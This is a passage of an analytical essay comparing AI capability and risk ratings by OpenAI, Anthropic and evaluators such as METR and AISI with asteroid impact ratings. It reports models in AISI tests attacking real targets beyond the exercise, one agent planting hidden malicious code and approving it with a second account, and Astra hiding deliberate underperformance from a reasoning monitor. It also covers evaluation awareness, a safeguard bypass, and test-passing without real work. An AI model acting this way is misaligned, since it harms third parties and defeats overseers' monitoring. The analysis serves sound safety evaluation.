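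These results strongly support the claim that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in software that professionals had worked hard to secure. They are less complete evidence that it met the definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. OpenAI described successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, but did not explicitly say which of the two conditions Astra satisfied. Its summary said that Astra could exploit "many well-protected systems", which matches the first condition. OpenAI may have had more results than it published, and describing them in detail could have helped attackers. Outsiders still had to trust its judgement that any unpublished evidence was enough to show that Astra met the definition.

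The further tests confirmed the provisional alarm, so new evidence was the main reason for the revision. Astra itself may also have changed a little, because OpenAI kept training it on a smaller scale after the break-in and taught it to refuse more harmful requests. That training would tend to make a model look less capable in tests, so it is unlikely to explain a higher rating.

OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on improved safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks from ExploitGym and, as bait, security systems they could attack instead of solving the task. Sol, with its normal safeguards off, went for the bait in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra,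 which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions.

News coverage confused capability with the risk that remains after protections are applied. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, though OpenAI had applied the word only to the model's capability. Releasing a product that poses a critical risk sounds reckless, but whether it is reckless to release a very capable product depends on how good its protections are.

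### Anthropic moves from "very low" to "low"

A week after the first Astra notice, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering events up to 15 July. Its ratings describe the chance of catastrophe that remains after safeguards, so they differ in kind from OpenAI's capability levels. Anthropic's policy names four threats:

- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons, which a model might help people with basic technical training to make
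- Novel chemical or biological weapons, which a model might help a well-funded team to develop
- Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that could sabotage important work and so make a later global catastrophe more likely
- Automated research and development, in which AI speeds up technical progress dangerously

The list omits cyberattacks, so Anthropic has no formal rating for the ability that put Astra at Critical. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic had still held back Claude Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

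The main change concerned misalignment. Anthropic's wording had begun to shift before it changed the risk level, and it expressed more concern in its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) than it had in its February *Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Date (2026) | Newest model covered | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
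| August | "Model 2", for internal use only | "Low" |

The category also changed slightly, as the matching chapter in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was titled "Sabotage". The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has not strictly defined "very low" or "low". An asteroid moves between Torino levels when a calculated number crosses a threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how far the risk moved in August.

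Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, and its blog post focused most on a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, after removing their normal safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. In the most serious action, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source program and used a second account to approve its own change.

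Anthropic also had incidents. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began looking through its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The long delay matters for the rating because Anthropic's argument depends partly on noticing bad behaviour. The company reasons that monitoring and tests would probably have revealed a model that was misaligned across a wide range of situations. Thezvi objects that Anthropic had just failed to notice models reaching real websites during its own tests. That failure weakens the evidence against Claude being widely misaligned, though it does not show that Claude is.

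Anthropic still thought its formal argument probably supported "very low", but it chose "low" because the incidents had made it less sure of the argument. Thezvi agreed with the decision but disputed that the argument supported "very low". Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment, which someone deliberately builds into a model, as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. This objection is sound unless Anthropic meant the words differently in the two places, which is possible because the levels are undefined.

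The revision therefore had two causes, the new evidence from the incidents and Anthropic's internal use of more capable models than it had in February. Anthropic gave the evidence as its reason, but that evidence was provisional. The institute's test took place after the period the Risk Report was meant to cover, and Anthropic had not yet read the test records.

### A February rating that needed a retraction

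The same document contains a less prominent revision that clearly corrected an error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed classifiers to block content about biological weapons in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4. From then until April 2026, the classifiers were off for the contractors who rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and only the contracting companies had vetted them.

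The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic's reviewers had no flags to review. When the company later searched the conversations it had kept, its automated check flagged 62 that were not part of authorised safety testing. It found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

Anthropic then retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". It had judged its models' February abilities correctly, but a protection it was relying on had a large gap. This was a retraction, because a proper check of Anthropic's own systems would have found the faulty setting. As with the biased images of March 2004, the issuer trusted an input that nothing had prompted it to recheck. Independent radar measurements exposed the Apophis problem within about a month, while Anthropic took about eleven months to find its error.

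The gap also complicates the account of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic responded to its uncertainty about the model by adding safeguards, as a precautionary classification is meant to ensure, but it did not apply them for one large group of users.

### Two thresholds with new definitions

Anthropic had rewritten two of its thresholds shortly before the August report. In May 2026 it revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying it wanted to track the threat it was most worried about. A model now meets the threshold if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Thezvi accepted this as the main scenario but worried that Anthropic would now ignore other ways a model could help.

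In July Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. A model meets the revised threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets it, if the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of growth into one. If computing power and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective resources by 9 in a year, progress at twice that speed would multiply them by 81.

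In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they doubled the speed of progress but only brought it back to normal after a slowdown, because progress overall would not be accelerating. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. It also means that AI could be doing half the work of advancing AI without meeting the threshold.

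Anthropic concluded in August that its models could not yet replace its researchers. In one of its tests, a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85 per cent. The score does not always rise from one model to the next. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, below the earlier Mythos Preview's 54.8 per cent.

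This conclusion has been getting harder to support for some time. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A precaution like the one it took with Opus 4 would have required classifying Claude Opus 4.6 as past the threshold. Anthropic did not do this, and instead published a separate report on the risk of sabotage. METR then found, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February rating of "very low" for automated research.

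If METR is right, the evidence available at the time did not support that rating. By August the rating was "low". The security blog post presents this as no change, which conflicts with METR's description of the rating in February. Either the rating rose in between or one of the two accounts is mistaken.

### Whether any developer has lowered a rating

In a formal downgrade, a developer would move the same model to a lower level on the same scale. None of the documents described above records one, but they come from only two companies, so a developer may still have made one. The release of GPT-2 comes closest, but OpenAI had no rating levels in 2019.

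Developers have little practical reason to lower an old model's danger rating. By the time a careful trial ends, the company has usually moved on to a stronger model that needs the same safeguards or better ones, so the lower rating would save it little work.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, once a model showed a certain ability to copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more tests and faster preparation but no longer triggers the safeguards automatically. It explained that it no longer thought the original level of ability called for ASL-3. No model's rating went down, but a future model with the same abilities would face weaker requirements.

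## Why AI capability ratings do not settle as orbits do

The record rating of 2004 MN4 fell to 0 within three days, but none of the AI ratings described above has come down like that. Developers' motives may explain part of the difference. Even a developer with no stake in the rating, though, would find it hard to issue an all-clear, because a capability is much harder to determine than an orbit.

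### One path, many abilities

2004 MN4 had one path, so an accurate sighting from any telescope helped to narrow the range of orbits it could be following, and old sightings remained useful. Even if astronomers had lost the asteroid for good after Christmas 2004, everyone would still have learned on 13 April 2029 whether it would hit Earth that day.

The internal numbers of an AI model can be just as fixed as an orbit, but what the model can do also depends on its tools, its computing time and the skill of the person using it. Two tests of Astra in OpenAI's system card for the model show how much this can matter. In one, the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

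OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, up to 64 helper agents and plenty of time to attack a hardened browser. They supervised the work but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours.

The two groups may have chosen different targets and allowed different amounts of computing. Still, someone who saw only Irregular's result could reasonably have concluded that hardened systems were beyond Astra.

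No date will settle the question either. A major attack using Astra would show that the danger was real. If there has been none by 2029, the model may still have had the ability, because the safeguards may have worked, defenders may have repaired their software in time, or nobody skilled enough may have tried.

### Why the best result can only rise

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test may still pass it later if someone finds a better prompt, tool or training method.

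The main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older model that exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of software flaw in one set of tests. Another group, Project Naptime, then gave it better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. OpenAI likewise describes its test results for Astra as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability.

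If evaluators rate a model by the best result anyone has got from it, and score every attempt correctly, new attempts can raise an unchanged model's rating but never lower it. A calibrated impact probability can move either way, because it already reflects what the next observations might show. The best result so far doesn't account for methods that nobody has tried yet, so it tends to understate what the model can do.

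Evaluators could add such an allowance. They would then have a reason to lower a rating, as well as raise it, if new methods helped less than expected. But it is hard to decide how big the allowance should be. For GPT-4 Turbo it would have had to be 95 percentage points, and adding that much to every score would make almost any model look dangerous. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators have no principled way to tell how close they have come to the most a model can do.

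They accept that the problem is smaller when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Evaluators then need to find only what attackers could find, and they can use tools that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that never refuses. OpenAI used such versions for some of its biology tests of Astra. In others, it counted every refusal as a correct answer. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63 per cent to 90 per cent, moving it from below the experts' mark of 80 per cent to above it.

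### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)^30, which is about 4 per cent when *p* is 10 per cent. The evaluators can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 10 per cent, but they cannot rule out a rate of 5 or even 2 per cent.

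Under the statisticians' *rule of three*, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a success. Getting the limit down to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and a 1 per cent chance per attempt gives a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

Small samples easily miss rare behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. At the lower rate, an evaluator who stopped after 30 runs would have seen no such attacks about 89 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's own test with bait, Astra had made no attacks. Six days after publishing the system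 card, the company added a warning that this result did not show that the model would respect limits elsewhere.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated attempts at the same task often are not. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If 30 failures come from six attempts at each of five tasks, they may be worth little more than five independent failures, which would leave room for a success rate of up to 45 per cent.

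Even a large and varied set of trials measures the success rate only under the conditions of the test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model saw five designed proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. Astra scored 0 per cent, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent. Exactly one protein in each group did bind, so picking one at random would be right about a fifth of the time. Astra did worse than that, which suggests a problem with the way it answered. OpenAI had not told it how many of the proteins would bind, so it may have named several or none. Running the same test a thousand more times would have put a much tighter upper limit on Astra's success rate under those instructions, but not on its ability to identify the protein that binds.

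*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what evaluators have to assume when they treat a model's failure on tests as evidence of safety. They have to assume that they have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, that they have adequately drawn out the model's abilities, and that a model would need to pass their test tasks before it could do the real, dangerous thing. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions.

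Outside reviewers can sometimes spot a weak assumption. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But they suspected that one of the automated tests had not drawn out the model's full abilities, and thought the conclusion relied too heavily on the judgement of a few experts.

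### What can lower a rating

Better elicitation cannot lower an unchanged model's rating, but evaluators may discover that an earlier result was too high. One common reason is that the answers were in the model's training data. In a public test of exploit writing, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a 2023 flaw and the patch for it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated Astra's perfect score, but its test on newer flaws still supported the Critical rating.

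Scoring errors can make a result too high or too low. A model may find a way to pass a task without doing the work, and removing that task will lower its score. But OpenAI found that the public scoring program for one cybersecurity test could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered, and this limited the scores models could reach.

A test can also be accurate and still overstate how useful a model is in practice. Test tasks usually come with clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer, and real work often has neither. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. Trials in real laboratories could lower a biology rating for the same reason. OpenAI said in the system card that further trials of this kind might change its decision to treat Astra as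 High in biology.

### METR's revised time horizons

Published measurements can also change because evaluators revise the test. METR's *time horizon* measures ability rather than danger, but it helps people judge the risks of AI that works on its own. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of software tasks, then has a model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

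METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, moved to different testing software, and then gave new estimates for 14 models, including these four.

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
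| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times as long as that of GPT-4 version 1106 on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones, though neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the estimated time for the time horizon to double also fell from 165 days to 131, although METR did not use exactly the same models for both figures.

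METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which were very wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5). Part of the revision corrected errors in old tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but much of it came from measuring a slightly different mix of work.

In March METR found a mistake in its calculation. The program had included a term that favoured flatter curves, and removing it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then examined how much other choices affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes.

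In another check, the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record better than it really was, its time horizon fell to 9 hours, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and pushing the 50 per cent point further out. METR concluded that the results of reasonable alternatives mostly fell within the published margins, and that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty.

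More tasks would narrow those margins, but they would not lead to a single correct time horizon for a model, because models are better at some kinds of work than others. Two sets of tasks can therefore give different time horizons for the same model and both be right, whereas two observatories that report different positions for an asteroid at the same moment cannot both be right.

### Models that recognise a test

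An asteroid follows the same path whether or not anyone is watching it, but an AI model may behave differently during a test. A model has *evaluation awareness* if it recognises that someone is testing it. Evaluators usually measure this by looking for remarks about testing in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

OpenAI took more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which several models had done. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran its own artificial scenarios. Astra showed awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at high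 effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of bad behaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

These tests examined how a model chooses to behave. A capability rating may be too low if a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate failures. The same program had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide deliberate failures, not that it tends to fail deliberately. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to sandbag secretly.

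Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests of alignment. Thezvi replied that it undermines them much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. This is a strong objection, since such a model would have the most reason to behave well during a test. Some evidence suggests that awareness does not explain everything. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned being in a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious violations than Sol. But that comparison could not exclude cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down.

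### Tests that become too easy

A test is *saturated* when the strongest models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. METR had timed people on only five of the January set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

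Developers have the same problem. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to identify High cybersecurity capability because recent models had saturated them. It also added a test in which models work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, and Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the problems within four attempts. In August Anthropic was less confident than before in one of its risk assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not by how much.

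Evaluators also run out of time. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models it had not measured. Apollo had three days to test Astra. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to a month earlier, a gap that thezvi thought seemed long now, though it would have been fine a year before.

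The record of observations for an asteroid keeps growing for decades, and each new sighting makes the old ones more useful. Much of the record for AI models starts again at every release, and once a company withdraws a model, outsiders may never be able to finish testing it. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, partly because some were no longer available.

### How publication changes the danger

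JPL's notices about 2004 MN4 had no effect on the asteroid, but an AI developer and its users can respond to a capability rating in ways that change the danger. OpenAI, for example, tightened its security when it announced its provisional rating of Astra. But safeguards help only while they are switched on, and The Next Web reported a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

Defenders can reduce the danger too. OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found, and passed them to the organisations that maintain the software. Once they fix a flaw, attacks that depend on it stop working. The Critical threshold refers to hardened systems in actual use, so a model could fall below it without changing if the world's software became much more secure.

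Publication may also help attackers by showing them that a kind of attack is possible and that a particular model is worth stealing or tricking. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into and the details of its methods because some systems might not have been fixed yet. It is unclear how much attackers learn from a rating alone. Even so, deciding what to publish is harder than it was for astronomers, who could publish an asteroid's predicted path without helping anyone make a collision more likely.

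Publishing the tests can also make later ratings less reliable, because developers may train new models on the questions, even by accident. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private and asks people not to train models on the rest. Astronomers can publish every sighting of an asteroid without making the next sighting less reliable.

A rating matters most before a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, it can respond to a higher rating by adding monitoring, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Barnett and Thiergart note that released or stolen weights put attackers on essentially the same footing as evaluators. Attackers can then retrain the model, connect it to new tools and use elicitation methods invented years later. A low rating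 at release would therefore have to remain true for as long as anyone kept a copy.

### Where AI ratings do settle

Astronomers in 2004 also worked with biased positions and faulty software, so the contrast between asteroids and AI can be exaggerated. Their estimates settled because new kinds of measurement, especially radar, exposed mistakes that more of the same data might have left hidden. AI evaluators can likewise expose mistakes by combining question sets, fresh tasks and trials with people, which are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

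Some AI ratings also settle quickly. OpenAI confirmed Astra's provisional Critical rating in 25 days. A single working attack on a hardened browser proved that the model could carry out such attacks, whatever failures followed. Showing that it could do the same to "many" critical systems took more evidence and some judgement, but there too, later failures could not cancel earlier successes. AI ratings are therefore easiest to settle when the danger is real, while most asteroid ratings settle when the danger is ruled out.

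Evaluators can still give a limited all-clear. They can report that a particular version of a model failed a particular set of tasks with particular tools and a fixed amount of computing, and that report will remain true. If the evaluators had more skill and better access than any likely attacker, their failure to get the model to do the tasks is also good evidence that attackers would fail. That conclusion holds only until someone improves the tools, changes the model or obtains the weights.

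## Incentives to soften or overstate, and who can check

Anyone who relies on a limited all-clear also has to trust the people who ran the tests. Asteroid ratings require less trust because asteroid positions are public and three centres calculate the odds with their own software. For 2024 YR4, the centres agreed to publish odds above 1 per cent at the same time, but other specialists could have repeated their calculations, and none of the centres has a commercial interest in the asteroid.

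An AI developer usually builds the model, chooses the tests, sets the threshold and writes up the results. It can also gain or lose a lot of money depending on the rating. Outsiders often can't repeat the tests because they lack the questions, the model or a version of it without safeguards.

Astronomers have also been accused of raising alarms to win funding, and the motive is plausible because asteroid surveys depend on public money. Two episodes count against the charge, because astronomers passed up attention that could have helped their budgets. In December 2004 the Pisa group held back what would have been a record rating while colleagues rechecked the data, and in March 1998 JPL publicly contradicted a worldwide alarm the day after it began. A motive is a good reason to check a rating, but a reviewer has to compare the rating with the evidence behind it to find out whether the issuer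 distorted it.

### Making a model look safer

A higher rating costs a developer money because it brings extra monitoring and security, as it did for Astra. The developer may also lose customers to a rival that releases first. It can avoid some of these costs by softening the rating, without publishing anything false.

A developer can make a model look less dangerous by testing it half-heartedly. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt per test can truthfully report a 5 per cent success rate. If it allowed 20 independent attempts, the model would succeed at least once 64 per cent of the time. Limiting how much computing the model can use has a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising those limits changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the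 apparent speed of progress.

A low limit is weak evidence of bad faith, since long tests are expensive. Weak elicitation does not always make a rating wrong. The reviewers who suspected it in one test of Claude Mythos 5.1 still agreed with Anthropic's rating.

A developer can also report late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. Even if it had, outsiders could not question the results during those weeks.

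A change to a threshold or safeguard standard is easier to see because both versions are usually public. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. The company explained the change, but the timing suggests another motive. To show that the change hid a weakness, though, critics would have to know whether Anthropic's security met the old standard, and only the company could tell them.

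Vague wording is the hardest method of softening a rating to expose, because no evidence can contradict a claim whose terms are undefined. METR avoided this problem by examining the reasoning behind Anthropic's February 2026 rating for automated research, and found the rating inadequately supported. Of these disputes, this one comes closest to showing that a developer softened a rating, but optimism or haste can produce a poorly supported rating as easily as commercial pressure can.

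### Making a model look more dangerous

A warning about what a model can do also advertises the model. Customers who hear that it can break into a well-defended browser will conclude that it is very good at programming. A company might also exaggerate a danger to win rules that cost its rivals more than they cost the company, or to justify selling a model only to selected customers.

The clearest case of a bad figure comes from a 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, by researchers from MIT's business school and Safe Security. The paper attributed about 80 per cent of ransomware attacks to AI. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.) Safe Security sells AI tools for managing cyber risk, so a frightening figure could help its business.

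That autumn the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper said, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI. It even included Emotet, malware several years older than the current generation of AI models. MIT then took the paper off its website and posted a note saying that the authors were updating it after recent reviews.

If Beaumont was right, this was a retraction even though MIT didn't call it one, because the paper's evidence had never supported the figure. Safe Security's commercial interest gave readers a reason for suspicion, but the evidence of distortion came from comparing the paper with what the criminal groups were doing. Beaumont could make that comparison because many companies and researchers track ransomware. When a developer warns about an unreleased model, hardly anyone outside the company can compare the warning with what the model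 does.

### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The abstract of its *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. The company also warned that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave access to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's stated reason was to give defenders more time to strengthen their systems.

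Some commentators suspected marketing. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, raised the possibility of "carefully crafted hype". The computer scientist Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cited early independent tests to suggest that Mythos might be little more than Claude Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. Newport recommended discounting almost everything AI companies claim until outsiders can verify it.

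Anthropic had something to gain. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, as the US aviation authority does with aircraft. The Mythos announcement helped that cause by leading the White House, according to Cybersecurity Dive, to rethink its hands-off approach to AI and consider mandatory reviews of new models.

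These facts are evidence of a motive, but they do not show whether the warning was accurate, because Anthropic would have gained the same attention and influence either way.

AISI's tests are more direct evidence of accuracy. AISI found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a flaw to find hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI ran its own tests and had no model to sell, so these results count against Newport's suggestion and show that the model's hacking ability was real. Within about a month of Anthropic's announcement, AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model, after Anthropic's, to complete one of those simulations.

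Security professionals mostly disputed the predicted effects of the ability. In Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said that what experts knew about its likely effects did not justify the reaction. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years", and that the bottleneck was confirming and fixing the flaws without breaking the software. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that criminals were already carrying out ransomware attacks in under an hour, mostly without AI.

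The same researcher accepted that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than older models, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Reuters published its assessment only about six weeks after the announcement, while Anthropic was still restricting access. The small number of new attacks in that period is weak evidence that the warning was exaggerated, because the restriction was meant to prevent them.

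Anthropic made mistakes in the system card. In a change log dated the day after publication, it said it had removed a quotation credited to Mythos that actually came from Claude Opus 4.6, and had corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. These mistakes suggest haste, but neither concerned Mythos's ability to find software flaws.

### From "too dangerous" to public release

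On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, and gave a separate model, Claude Mythos 5, to partners it had already vetted. Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026). It attributed the release to safeguards that blocked dangerous uses. It had changed the protections without lowering its assessment of what the models could do, although a sceptic could see the release as an admission that the April warning had been inflated.

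Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials appeared to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards but had given no details in their letter. Anthropic had watched a demonstration of the technique and considered it minor. The technique had uncovered a few simple, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

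Anthropic stressed the danger in April, when it was choosing to restrict a model, and played it down in June, when the government was imposing a restriction. Both positions supported leaving the release decision with Anthropic, as one would expect if it were acting in its own interest.

But both claims could be true. The April claim was about what Mythos could do, and a Cisco executive told Reuters that the model had fewer guardrails than earlier ones. The June claim was about how much of that ability one technique could unlock in Fable, a different product with stronger safeguards. Anthropic added that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and that none had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks.

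Settling the dispute would have required an independent test of the government's technique on harder targets, but the government's letter did not contain enough detail for one. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

The shutdown is also some evidence against the charge that Anthropic warned about AI to burden its rivals, since the restriction applied to Anthropic's own products. It does not rule out that motive, because a company can favour rules that later hurt it. Critics had another reason for suspicion in July, when Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused to sign an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Those models compete with Anthropic's paid service. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and described the less capable ones as "a public good".

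Amodei also answered the more general complaint that AI leaders frighten people. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei blames the public's negative view of AI mainly on a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. He thinks the fairest criticism is that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Amodei was responding to the charge that warnings damage AI's reputation, so his answer doesn't help establish whether the Mythos warning was accurate.

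On the published evidence, Anthropic did not invent the model's abilities. Its forecast that severe consequences could follow if such models spread was the weaker part of its warning, because it depended on how quickly attackers and defenders would adapt, which capability tests cannot determine.

OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra is harder to dismiss as advertising because the company also paused some of the model's development, which it would not have needed to do if it wanted only publicity. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on testing the model.

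Later results from outside the company also support the warning. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. A practice network cannot reproduce every defence in a real one, but AISI, not OpenAI, designed this one.

### What AISI can see

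Among outside evaluators, AISI comes closest to the role of an independent asteroid centre, and it gets more access than most. It thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for access for its work on safeguards, which included non-public tools and details of how their protections worked.

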